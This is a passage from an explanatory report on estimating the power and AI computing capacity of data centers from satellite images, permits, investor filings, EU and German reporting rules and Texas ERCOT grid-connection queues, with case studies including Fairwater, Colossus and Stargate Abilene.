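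According to Cottier and Bye, the cooling model gave 286 MW of IT power for the four buildings in Horinger's West and South zones that looked complete. Epoch AI multiplies this by 76% to account for unused racks, which gives about 217 MW. The August total of 170 MW excluded Building 2, in the West zone, because it had shown no sign of running. Epoch AI expects Building 2 to start in December 2026, three months after a local government announced that the building had passed a completion check.

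### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI has compared its cooling model with other evidence at several sites. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly exact. Where it had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that value. Epoch AI also estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 300 MW, that is a range of about 214 to 420 MW.

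These results probably overstate the model's accuracy somewhat. The largest error was higher at first, and Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference data, so the 77% to 118% range doesn't show how accurate it would be on sites outside that data. Some of the reference values are themselves estimates. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Faster fans remove more heat, and a still picture doesn't show fan speed. Epoch AI says it hasn't seen errors that large in practice.

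Researchers disagree about how useful satellite pictures are. In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing and policy, argued that the pictures are of limited use because they don't easily reveal the number of chips, their type or the power they consume. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that pictures can't show chips but defends them as a way to check construction and broadly estimate capacity. Epoch AI's record supports the Federation's view on power. Its error, a factor of 1.4, is much smaller than the error from guessing the wrong chips, which can be as large as a factor of five, but it is still too large to tell whether a site is just above or just below a legal limit.

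### Cooling that is hard to read

The biggest known error came from misidentifying the equipment. When Epoch AI first applied its cooling tower model to Fairwater in Wisconsin, it estimated 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. The fans were part of air-cooled equipment, not cooling towers. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, reported that Fairwater sends hot water through cooling fins on each side of the building and cools them with 172 fans, each 20 feet (about 6 meters) across. The cooling tower fans in Omaha are close to that size, so the two types are easy to confuse from above. Evaporating water carries away much more heat than blowing air over dry fins, so each fan at Fairwater removes far less heat than the model assumed.

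Epoch AI now estimates the building's IT power at 369 MW, a quarter of the first result, and doesn't list the cooling model among its methods for the site. The mistake was easy to catch because the first result was absurdly high, but an error of a factor of 1.5 might have gone unnoticed.

Forecasts for the site have changed too. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW by late 2027, when a fourth building would open, but described this as more speculative than its other estimates. By May 2026, pictures showed that Microsoft had regraded the land for a new design with nine smaller buildings. Epoch AI now expects 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2.

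Epoch AI doesn't apply its cooling model to Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. The buildings are easy to recognize as Amazon's, as the search in Mississippi showed, but estimates of their power have to rely on other evidence, such as Amazon's statement of how many chips it had at New Carlisle.

Pictures of substations can sometimes help in estimating a site's power. In July 2024 the local utility in Memphis published a satellite picture of the Colossus 1 site, marking an existing 8 MW substation and the location of a future 150 MW one. Later pictures showed a third substation about as large as the 150 MW one. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, and the utility had announced another 150 MW for the site. The estimate worked because the utility had already published the capacity of the similar substation next door;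 the third substation's size alone would have been a poor guide to its capacity.

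## What do permits, filings and mandatory reports reveal?

The estimate for the third substation in Memphis depended on a number the local utility had published. Permits, contracts and company filings supply many figures that pictures can't, including a site's planned size and sometimes its exact power. But companies write most of these documents to get something, such as permission to run a generator or a lower tax bill, so the figures are often not quite the ones an analyst needs.

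Many local governments in the United States post permits in online databases, and Epoch AI searches them with AI tools and some manual checking. When its researchers can't find a site in pictures, they sometimes get the address from a permit. UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources* lists the records behind another public tracker, including air permits in Virginia and California, planning registers in Ireland, and county records of who owns each parcel. Other places publish much less, and some sites have no documents online.

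### Air permits

Diesel generators and gas turbines pollute the air, so a US developer normally needs an air permit from a state or local agency before installing them. The application lists the number of machines and the capacity of each. It often includes blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the name of the owner.

In November 2026, for example, Mississippi's environmental regulator was considering an application from AVAIO Digital, a developer, for 50 backup generators at a data center in Rankin County. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) gives the capacity of each engine as 3 MW, for a total of 150 MW. If that were exactly enough to power the whole site, its IT power would be 107 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4, or 125 MW at 1.2. Operators often install a few spare generators in case some fail to start, which would make the true figure lower.

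The permit would let each engine run for up to 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance, and without limit in emergencies. The site would draw its power from somewhere else the rest of the time, so the permit wouldn't show how much electricity the site uses.

Epoch AI notes that operators often size their backup generators for a site's peak demand, but the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup than that. This is probably because AI training tolerates power cuts better than most other computing does. A cloud company that hosts banks and hospitals has to keep nearly all of its servers running. A company training a model saves copies of its progress, so in a power cut it loses the work since the last copy and the time it takes to restart. It can therefore back up only the cooling, the stored data and the chips that serve users, and let the rest go down.

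Backing up everything is also harder at a very large site. A data center with 1 GW of facility power would need more than 330 generators of the Rankin County size, and each one adds to the pollution that the permit has to cover. Total generator capacity is therefore a fair guide to the size of an ordinary data center, but at a very large AI site it may be well below peak demand, so equating the two could underestimate the site's size.

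Permits for gas turbines can overstate a data center's power demand. A company that makes its own electricity needs spare turbines for breakdowns and maintenance, and may install extra ones for future growth.

### Building and water permits

Developers apply to the city or county for building permits and to environmental agencies for water permits, usually before construction starts. Building permit applications give the number and size of the buildings and sometimes a schedule. Water documents can give the capacity of the cooling towers, as the document for Google's Omaha site did.

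These documents describe a plan, which may change. In November 2025 Epoch AI used construction progress and the schedules in permit applications to forecast that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would open in March 2026 and the whole site by September 2027. The first phase opened in April 2026, a few weeks later than forecast. Microsoft then redesigned the rest of the site, and the forecast for it now extends into 2028.

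Construction can also begin before a company has the required permits. In November 2026 Mississippi's environmental regulator released details of penalties against SpaceXAI, the part of Elon Musk's SpaceX that used to be xAI. According to Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026), the regulator alleges that the company started building in Southaven without the permits that state water pollution laws require. Anyone who relied on those permits to learn of new construction would have found out late, while free satellite images can show cleared land within days.

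### Tax abatement agreements

A tax abatement agreement lowers a developer's local taxes in return for investment. The developer and the local government usually sign it early, because the developer wants to know its costs before building. Epoch AI has used one as a source on a data center that Crusoe, the developer of Stargate Abilene, is building in Goodnight, Texas.

The main number in these agreements is usually a sum of money. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networks and $12 billion for the buildings, land and utility works. An analyst can use these figures to convert the sum in an agreement into megawatts, but has to know which of these costs the sum covers.

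The IT power implied by a project's reported cost depends heavily on what that cost covers. SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center* (2026) gives the Southaven project's cost as $20 billion. That would pay for about 530 MW of IT power if it includes the computers, or about 1,670 MW if it covers only the buildings, land and utility works.

Promises of jobs are even less useful for estimating size, because data centers need few workers and the number of workers has little to do with the number of chips. Harress reports that the wider Southaven development should include six data centers and create 100 jobs.

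### Utility contracts

In most US states, a public commission regulates the prices and investments of private electric utilities. A utility that wants to build power plants or lines for a large data center usually has to apply for the commission's approval, often years before the site needs the power. The filing can include the size and length of the contract and the cost of the new equipment, but utilities often ask to keep the data center's exact demand confidential. A 2025 Texas law goes further by requiring large electricity users to disclose some of their plans.

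A contract is better evidence of future demand than an announcement, because the company usually has to pay something even if it never uses the power. But the equipment a utility builds doesn't match the data center's demand exactly. Entergy, a utility in the southern United States, has a 20-year agreement to supply Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, and the power infrastructure for it will cost about $20 billion. At an October 2026 hearing, an Entergy executive conceded that some of the plants would not be paid off when the agreement ended. Other customers could then have to pay the rest. Entergy is building for a longer period than Meta has signed up for, and new plants also have to cover breakdowns and reserves, so their total capacity would overstate what Meta expects to draw.

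### Statements to investors

Public companies must tell investors about significant costs and risks, and can face penalties for misleading them, so their filings are more reliable than press releases. SpaceX, which had taken over xAI earlier in 2026, went public that June and raised $75 billion, according to Gaffney in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. That October, about two weeks before the regulator released the details, the company told investors it thought the possible fines over water permits could reach $6.1 million.

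Investor statements are limited because they often describe the whole company. A total in gigawatts may combine dozens of sites and include capacity that the company has contracted for but hasn't built.

Executives' informal statements can also come before any official record. In the fall of 2026 the *Mississippi Independent* asked SpaceXAI, eight Southaven officials and the state regulator about an unreported data center called Spam, and none confirmed it. Musk then wrote on X that Spam was on track to open in December and another site, Gun Range, by the end of November. The post was useful evidence that both sites existed, but the dates were only forecasts, and Musk had an interest in making the work sound fast.

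### Cross-checking Stargate Abilene

Each kind of evidence can be wrong in a different way, so Epoch AI compares as many kinds as it can find. Its six estimates of facility power per building at Stargate Abilene in Texas range from 139 to 190 MW. Some are direct reports of power capacity, and others come from Epoch AI's cooling model or the number of chips.

Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent figure, rather than the midpoint of the range, about 165 MW. It generally trusts estimates based on the number of chips more than those based on cooling equipment, because the cooling equipment may be larger than the computers need.

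The formulas for converting power into chips give a way to test the 147 MW:

1. At a peak PUE of 1.4, a building with 147 MW of facility power has 105 MW of IT power.
2. Each B200 GPU needs 2.09 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment.
3. The building can therefore run about 50,000 of these GPUs.

This kind of check can also show whether Nvidia's name "GB200" refers to one GPU or two. A building with 100,000 GPUs would need about 290 MW, far more than any of the six estimates, so a promise of "50,000 GB200s" per building would have to mean 50,000 GPUs.

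At 147 MW each, the campus's eight buildings would draw about 1,180 MW in total, with estimates ranging from 1,110 MW to 1,520 MW. The difference of about 400 MW is enough to power a large AI data center.

Six estimates that agree are weaker evidence if they share a source. Crusoe published both the power capacity and the number of GPUs for Abilene. If it later changed the design, both numbers would be out of date but would still agree. A satellite picture of the cooling equipment is a better check on Crusoe's figures, because it shows what the company installed.

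### The gas turbines in Memphis

Colossus 1, in Memphis, shows how far the official record can lag behind a data center's capacity. The site began running in the summer of 2024. Data Center Dynamics reported that it had a capacity of 150 MW but a grid connection of only 8 MW, which the utility raised to 150 MW that November. Before the upgrade, the site would have needed more than 140 MW from other sources to run at full capacity.

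xAI made up the difference with gas turbines. The Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, considered them temporary and didn't require a permit if they stayed for less than a year. As a result, there was no permit to show how many turbines there were or how much power they could supply.

The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit group of lawyers, kept count of the turbines instead. The table's permit column shows how many turbines xAI was allowed to run under an air permit.

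| Date | Turbines with a permit | What outsiders found |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 0 | The law center believed there were 18 turbines |
| April 2025 | 0 | Thermal pictures showed more than 30 running |
| July 1, 2025 | 0 | A satellite picture showed at least 24 on the site |
| July 2, 2025 | 15 | No new count |

xAI applied for its permit in the winter of 2024–25, about six months after the turbines had started running, according to Wittenberg (2025), in *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*. The application was for 15 turbines.

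The county granted the permit on July 2, 2025. The Southern Environmental Law Center objected in *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) that the decision ignored the turbines the permit didn't cover. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, and Young, Gifted & Green, a local group, appealed. On December 15, 2025, the county's air pollution board upheld the permit by six votes to one.

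By then xAI had removed the temporary turbines, which helped its case. Its lawyer also argued that the law on temporary turbines was "clear as mud". Tri-State Defender reported that the health department's lawyer agreed, and that federal officials had told the department such turbines didn't need permits. Opponents disagree. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* calls them unpermitted and notes that xAI removed them only after getting its permit for the permanent ones.

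The delay matters more than the legal dispute for estimating the site's size, because for about a year an analyst who used only air permits would have concluded that Colossus 1 had no turbines. Even after July 2025, the permit covered only part of the site's power supply, because the data center also drew electricity from the grid.

### The same pattern in Southaven

xAI did much the same for Colossus 2, on a larger scale. That data center is in Memphis too, but its main power plant is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines there wouldn't need permits. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, explains the two reasons. Each turbine sat on a trailer, which in the regulator's view made it mobile, and each would stay for less than 12 months.

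Once again the number of turbines came out piece by piece:

- **Summer 2025:** xAI began operating 18 turbines, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).
- **April 2026:** The NAACP sued xAI and counted at least 27 turbines in its complaint, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW.
- **June 2026:** Recent court filings put the number at 57.
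- **July 14, 2026:** Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) gave the number as 59, based on messages between regulators and the company.
- **Later in July 2026:** The number had reached 69.

Some of the increase was real growth, but Gaffney reports that the regulator's count of 69 was also more than double what the company had previously acknowledged. Much of the information came from the lawsuit and the regulators' correspondence, which an outsider can't count on having for other sites. Black fabric covers the fence, so people on the road couldn't easily check. The turbines are visible from the air, though, and thermal drone footage in Floodlight's *A different set of rules* showed them running.

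Counting turbines isn't enough to estimate the plant's capacity, because turbines vary in size. The 27 in the NAACP's complaint averaged about 18 MW each. At that average, 69 turbines would supply about 1,260 MW, but Gaffney gives the plant's capacity in July as about 1,775 MW.

Even the plant's correct capacity would have overstated the data center's power demand at the time. Epoch AI's June estimate for Colossus 2 was 946 MW of IT power, or about 1,320 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. The plant could supply a third more than that. The extra turbines may have been spares, or the company may have installed them for computers that hadn't arrived yet. Epoch AI's estimate has since risen to 1,246 MW of IT power, which would need about 1,740 MW of facility power at the same PUE.

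The company and the authorities have since moved toward a plant that matches its permits. Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*, reports that SpaceXAI and the regulator agreed in July 2026 to remove all the temporary turbines. The company had shut off the first 11 by the end of August. Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*, reports that the state's permit board upheld a permit for 41 permanent turbines at a hearing on November 9–10. Until the company has removed the last temporary turbine, neither 41 nor 69 is a reliable guide to how many turbines are running.

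The lawsuit could make air permits a more timely source at other sites. On October 30, 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss it and ruled that the Southaven turbines weren't exempt as mobile sources. The judge accepted that the state had told xAI they were exempt, but said that didn't bind the court. The case is ongoing, but if other courts agree with the ruling, companies will find it harder to run turbines for a year before they appear in a permit.

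### What operators must report regardless of any project

The documents so far exist because a company wanted to build or sell something. Some governments also require operators to report on data centers that are already running, and the European Union has the broadest scheme. Under its Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power must report every year to a European database. Sites that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt.

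The 500-kilowatt threshold is low enough to catch every large AI data center outside that exemption, since that much power would run only about 240 B200 GPUs. The reports include each site's IT power and its energy use for the year, which together show how busy the computers were. Permits and satellite pictures can't show that.

But the public can't see the entries for individual sites. The European Commission publishes only totals and averages for each country and for the EU, and the regulation keeps the rest confidential. The published figures sort data centers by size, but the top group starts at 10 MW, so a 1 GW campus would be in the same group as a 15 MW one. The EU directive behind the scheme also requires operators to publish some information themselves, with an exception for trade secrets.

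Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 sets a lower threshold, 300 kilowatts of connected power. It requires operators to publish figures for each data center every year and send them to a federal register. This makes Germany the best of the three places to find an energy figure for a named site.

The United States has no comparable scheme. Nine of 50 facilities replied to the Energy Information Administration's pilot survey of data centers, too few for a reliable national total, let alone a picture of individual sites. The US Environmental Protection Agency keeps public pollution and enforcement records on individual facilities, which UnGovr uses to identify sites and check their history of violations. Outsiders can therefore find out more easily whether a data center broke the rules for its generators than how much electricity it used.

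## What do grid connection queues show, and how much of them will be built?

Most large data centers need a grid connection, and developers usually have to request one more than a year before a site opens. These requests could show outsiders early on where companies plan to build. In Texas, however, they add up to an implausible amount of demand. By mid-2026, companies had asked ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, to connect more than 438 GW of new demand (ERCOT, 2026). Nearly 90% of it was for data centers. The total reached an estimated 474 GW in August, according to *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026).

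The data centers in ERCOT's June queue would use about 390 GW. That is 13 times Epoch AI's estimate of what all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need. As of June, demand on the whole ERCOT grid had never gone above 85.5 GW. ERCOT (2026) acknowledges that developers won't build every project that has asked for a connection.

### Power plants have a separate queue

Grid operators also keep a queue of power plants that want to connect. In Texas, it is easy to confuse with the large-load queue because the two are almost the same size. New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW* puts the power plant queue at 452 GW. Hobbs (2025) reports in *System Planning and Weatherization Update* that ERCOT received 225 new requests from large loads in 2025 and was also processing 1,999 requests from power plants, 77% of them for solar farms or energy storage.

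Confusing the queue for power plants with the queue for large loads, such as data centers, leads to bad estimates of how many data centers companies will build. The best-known completion rate, 13%, comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and is for power plants. Applying it to the Texas queue for large loads in June would give 57 GW of new demand, but that estimate has no basis because data center projects fail for their own reasons, such as losing a tenant to another site. Texas doesn't have a better rate yet because ERCOT set up its first process for studying large loads in March 2022, and most of the requests are much newer.

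### From request to switching on

In Texas, anyone planning a new site of 75 MW or more, or an expansion of that size, has to go through ERCOT's process. Getting in line takes only an information form, according to Cobler (2026), in *Texas grid regulator to consider new rules for data centers*. To get further, the developer needs studies of what the new site would do to the grid. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) describes three main ones:

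- A steady-state study simulates the grid with the new site running and checks whether the failure of a line or power plant would overload something else.
- A short-circuit study works out how much current would flow in a fault, so that engineers can choose breakers able to interrupt it.
- A stability study tests whether the grid would settle down again after a sudden disturbance.

Until 2026 the local utility did these studies one project at a time. That worked badly once hundreds of projects were waiting, because each new project nearby could make earlier studies out of date. ERCOT now plans to study projects in groups, starting with one called Batch Zero. ERCOT will run one steady-state study and a stability screening for the whole grid, then tell each developer how much power it can have in each year from 2028 to 2032.

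Suppose a developer asks for 500 MW in every year. ERCOT finds that the grid could reliably serve 80 MW of this in 2028, 300 MW in 2029, 250 MW in 2030 and 500 MW after that. An allocation can't shrink from one year to the next, so ERCOT cuts the 2029 figure to 250 MW. It also doesn't allocate less than 100 MW to an ordinary project of this size, so the developer gets nothing in 2028.

A developer that accepts its allocation signs an interconnection agreement with the utility. ERCOT then repeats the study with only the projects that signed, because some of the planned lines may no longer be necessary. It publishes a plan for the lines that are still needed, and the utilities build them. Before starting up, a site must also pass a stability check, which ERCOT runs every three months. If the site needs a new line to reach full power, ERCOT must approve the increase in writing once the line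 is working.

The table shows how much of this outsiders can see. The lead times are minimums for projects whose allocation depends on the Batch Zero study, since they can't start up before January 2028.

| Step | What becomes public | What stays confidential | Shortest lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Total MW requested, share from data centers | Company, location and size of each project | 18 months |
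| Deposit and proof of land | Rules on the amount | Who has paid, and for which site | 17 months |
| Study results (April 2027) | Little beyond totals | Each project's allocation for each year | 9 months |
| Agreement (June 2027) | Totals that utilities give investors | Names and terms | 6 months |
| Transmission plan (fall 2027) | New lines, their cost and the reason for them | Details of the customers behind each line | A few months |
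| Switching on | Total MW running or approved to run | Each site's own demand | None |

Many projects will have much longer lead times. When ERCOT has no date for a line that a project needs, it assumes by default that the line will open in 2034. The study dates may also slip. ERCOT paused Batch Zero in August 2026 for a state audit, and Utility Dive (2026) reported that ERCOT didn't know how much this would delay the results.

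Most of what an analyst would want is confidential. Developers have to tell their utility how many backup generators they plan, how big each one is, how they will buy power, and when each phase will start. The utility can share the most sensitive of this information only with ERCOT and the state's utility commission. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), presented to state senators in April, describes an online portal that ERCOT is building, but the portal is for customers to look up their own projects.

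Some project details come out because companies argue about the rules in public. ERCOT automatically accepted a project's finished studies only if the project had met certain conditions by March 4, 2026. The company Cholla asked ERCOT to move the date to March 17 and filed a history of Project Venus to support its request. Project Venus probably met the conditions between those two dates. ERCOT kept the March 4 date.

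### Why developers ask for more than they will build

Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives a breakdown of the queue from ERCOT's monthly report for April 2026, when the total was 445.8 GW:

| Status | GW | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321.0 | 72% |
| ERCOT reviewing studies | 93.7 | 21% |
| Studies finished, agreements and payments in place | 22.0 | 5% |
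| Approved to start up but not yet operating | 3.2 | 1% |
| Operating | 5.9 | 1% |

Nearly three quarters of the requested power was for projects, or parts of projects, with no studies at ERCOT. New Project Media reports that ERCOT has only minimal information about many of these.

Speculation is one reason for the excess. Matthew Boms, who heads the Texas Advanced Energy Business Alliance, told Cobler that speculators join the queue to profit from a "gold rush" without doing the work needed to finance and build a data center. A place in line costs little and could be valuable to someone who wants to build.

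Serious companies also ask for more than they need. A company that wants one site may file requests in several places, see which utility can connect it first, and drop the others. ERCOT's new rules require developers to say whether they have a similar request elsewhere in Texas that, if approved, would lead them to withdraw the current request, move it, delay it by a year or more, or change its size by at least 20%. The rules don't cover requests in other states.

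Developers can keep several possible sites available without buying the land. They can buy an option, which usually costs a small part of the land's price and gives them the right to buy or lease it later.

Requests from rival developers can also count the same customer more than once. Suppose three developers compete to rent a 500 MW site to an AI company. If each requests power at two locations, the queue grows by 3,000 MW even though only 500 MW will be built. The disclosure rule would reveal only 1,500 MW of the 2,500 MW excess, because each developer would have to report its own second location but not its rivals' requests, which it might not know about.

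### How Batch Zero sorts the requests

ERCOT's rules for Batch Zero, which the state commission approved in June 2026, sort projects into three classes by how far along they are:

- **Base load:** ERCOT treats the project's power as already promised and doesn't study it again. This class includes sites that are already running.
- **Studied load:** The project is in the new study and may get all the power it asked for, some of it, or none.
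- **Excluded load:** The project has to wait for a later group. ERCOT expects to take applications for the next one, Batch 1, in summer 2027.

A site that isn't running yet usually qualifies as base load by having a complete and valid set of studies. ERCOT reviews the less advanced projects in the order they finished their studies and agreements. It accepts a project's studies only if they accounted for every accepted project nearby. A project whose studies left out a neighbor ahead of it drops to the studied class.

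The developer also has to own the land, have a contract to buy it, or have a lease that runs for at least five years after the site reaches full demand. It has to pay for its own connection and put up security for any wider grid upgrades it makes necessary. Then it has to meet one of two sets of conditions. In the first, the developer:

1. has ordered all equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive,
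2. has told the utility to start building the connection, and
3. will use the site itself or has a contract of at least five years with a company that will.

In the second, it has all the local approvals it needs and has signed contracts with builders for the whole site and its substation.

The first set limits double counting by rival developers fairly well, since a customer is unlikely to sign five-year contracts with three of them for the same computers. The second set doesn't require a customer. A developer with enough money could start building, qualify as base load and look for a tenant later, so a project in the firmest class may still have no tenant.

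The studied class is easier to enter. A project needs one approved study, an option on the land, and security of $50,000 per MW, or $50 million for a 1 GW site. That is less than 0.2% of the roughly $27–32 billion the site would cost, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. A company with a good enough credit rating can offer a guarantee instead of cash. The requirement should remove many small speculators, but a large company could easily keep requests open for two or three sites.

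Developers must swear to their answers before a notary, and ERCOT can remove a project over a false statement. Baker Botts' *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026) reports that ERCOT sent utilities provisional classifications on September 3. ERCOT was still checking them in the fall, and the forms on its *Large Load Integration* page show that developers must go through this verification before a classification becomes final.

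Outside estimates of how much power will qualify vary widely. Enverus, an energy data company, scored 197 projects on 12 signs of readiness and estimated before the July deadline that 55 of them, totaling 21.7 GW, would enter Batch Zero. That is probably too low. One utility, CenterPoint, expected 14 GW of its customers' projects to be eligible (Walton 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas' 'Batch Zero' large-load interconnection*). Another, AEP Texas, has 41 GW under contract through 2030, according to Data Center Frontier, although some of that may not qualify. Enverus also may not have known about every project, since by September ERCOT was preparing to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*).

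### Discounting a queue

Grid planners have to turn the queue into a forecast because power plants and lines take years to build. ERCOT's preliminary forecast in April 2026 put peak demand at 367.8 GW in 2032, more than four times the record. Large loads made up over 250 GW of that. ERCOT says its forecasts are wrong because so many data centers ask for connections too early. In June, Hobbs (2026) told ERCOT's board in *System Planning and Weatherization Update* that some reports on whether Texas will have enough power would be late because the long-term forecast wasn't final.

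One way to correct a forecast is to multiply the queue by the share of past projects that started up as expected. ERCOT considered using this share, which it called a "realization rate", for data centers and other computing sites, but decided that the projects that qualify for Batch Zero would be a more reliable basis for planning new lines. That seems like the better choice, because only 5.9 GW of large loads were operating in April, so a historical rate would rest on a small number of mostly early projects. The rate would also treat a site under construction and a speculative application as equally likely to succeed.

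Analysts can also discount each stage of the queue separately. The following percentages are made up, but they show how the calculation works with the April figures:

1. Count all 5.9 GW that are already operating.
2. Assume that developers finish 90% of the 25.2 GW with approvals or agreements, which adds 22.7 GW.
3. Assume that they finish 30% of the 93.7 GW under review, which adds 28.1 GW.
4. Assume that they finish 5% of the 321 GW without studies, which adds 16.1 GW.

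The total is about 73 GW. It falls to 63 GW if developers finish only 2% of the projects without studies, and rises to 89 GW if they finish 10%. These projects are the least reliable part of the queue, and they make up so much of it that a small change in their assumed completion rate moves the forecast by more than the combined demand of all the large loads now operating in Texas.

Counting only projects with finished studies and agreements would reduce the April queue to 31.1 GW, or 7% of the total. This is a useful rough count of advanced projects, but it isn't a completion rate, because some of them may still fail and some of the projects left out will eventually open. A forecast for 2027 could reasonably use a figure like this, but a forecast for 2032 would have to allow for projects that have barely started.

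### What the queue shows about AI computing

A queue is a fair guide to the direction of demand over a year or more. Henry's *Large Load Update* (2026) reports that the demand ERCOT was studying nearly tripled in 11 months, from just under 72 GW to over 200 GW. Even if developers build only a small part of that, the growth is hard to explain without a real increase in the number of companies that want to build. Changes from month to month are a much weaker guide. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) attributes the jump past 410 GW in the spring to a large set of requests from one utility, Oncor. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) notes that cancellations had reduced the total slightly a few weeks earlier.

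The queue also shows roughly where data centers may be built, mostly at the level of a utility's territory. AEP Texas said in the spring that it had 78 active requests from data centers, totaling 52 GW. The transmission plan due in fall 2027 should narrow down the locations, because a large new line or substation has to go near the customers who need it. An analyst could then search free satellite images of that area for cleared land.

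ERCOT says most developers expect their projects to be running by 2030. At the time Henry describes, most aimed to start by the second quarter of 2028. These dates are developers' hopes. Developers expected 80 of the projects to use more than 1 GW each, but only three of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database can draw that much today. ERCOT's allocations for each year will be a better guide to when projects can start, although the public will see only totals, if anything.

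The queue can't show how much AI computing Texas will have, partly because the figures for data centers often include bitcoin mines, as AEP Texas's do. A request for 1 GW could therefore mean no AI computing at all. It could also mean about one million H100e, if the site were as efficient as Lake Mariner, which uses Google's TPUs, and had a peak PUE of 1.4. Newer chips would raise that number, and a company planning a site for 2030 may not have chosen its chips yet.

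The requested figure can also differ from what a site takes from the grid. ERCOT offers two new kinds of connection that give one site two power figures. Under one, a developer with its own generators agrees to limit what it takes from the grid. For example, a 600 MW site with a 250 MW limit and 300 MW of generators could use up to 550 MW with all its generators running. Under the other, a developer agrees to let ERCOT cut its use to a lower level when local lines are full. In both cases, an analyst who took the lower figure as the site's total power would underestimate its computing power.

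Even an official with access to ERCOT's confidential files might not be able to tell which projects are for AI. The Batch Zero rules require developers to disclose details of their power, land, permits, backup generators and schedules, but not the type of chip or the purpose of the computing.

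## Which AI computing do energy records miss?

Epoch AI's database combines satellite pictures, permits and company filings but still leaves out about half of the world's AI computing. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% chance that the true share was between 30% and 79%. Epoch AI calculated this figure by comparing the computing power at the listed sites with its estimate of all the AI chips that companies have sold.

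The sites in the database, 99 at the latest count, have a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. If the missing sites do as much computing per megawatt, they have about 18 GW. Epoch AI's range implies 4 to 37 GW of missing power. Older or less efficient chips at the missing sites would raise these estimates.

The database opened in November 2025 with 13 US sites. By mid-September 2026 it had 86 sites, and Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 44%. Adding 13 more sites since then has raised that estimate by only two percentage points, probably because companies were installing new chips elsewhere at the same time.

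### Where the missing computing is

Much of the missing computing is probably in ordinary data centers that belong to well-known companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If that share still holds and 54% of computing is missing from the database, other owners can account for at most 29 of those 54 percentage points, so the five companies must own at least 25. But 54% is a central estimate. If the database really covered 79%, other owners could account for all of the missing 21%.

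Epoch AI also mostly limits its database to data centers that opened in 2024 or later, and it looks for the largest ones first. A 2019 building where a cloud company later installed AI chips would usually be missing, even if it had a public permit and visible chillers. The 46% therefore measures what one research group has cataloged so far, and a larger effort with the same methods would find more.

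Smaller sites are harder to catalog because there are so many of them. Epoch AI says its database has a gap in data centers under 100 MW, which could add up to a significant amount of computing. If all the missing 18 GW were at 50 MW sites, there would be about 370 of them, nearly four times as many sites as the database has now. Each would need its own search for pictures and permits.

Some countries publish very little. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that reuses Epoch AI's data, reports that three of the 86 sites in the September version were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. China has about 11% of the world's AI computing, measured by power, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. Epoch AI already accepts smaller sites outside the United States to make up for this gap. For Huawei's Horinger campus, Epoch AI had no permits or utility filings, so it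 relied on satellite pictures, company disclosures and its knowledge of which chips Huawei could get. These sources were enough to estimate the size of a campus it already knew about, but researchers also often use permits to find sites.

Developers can also keep their names off a project by filing through a subsidiary or asking local officials to sign confidentiality agreements. This usually hides the developer's identity more than the site itself. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 Cleanview, a company that tracks US power and data center projects, identified Amazon as the developer of an 8,000-acre site in Pecos County, Texas. A site that large is easy to see from above, but an analyst who doesn't know the developer has to guess which chips it will hold, and that guess can change the estimate of computing power severalfold.

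### How detection fails as sites get smaller

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what an outside observer could notice at three sizes of data center. They assumed about 1 kilowatt per H100e, which agrees with the earlier example, where one gigawatt of facility power supported about 1.0 million H100e.

| Size | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Customers with a similar steady load |
|---|---|---|---|
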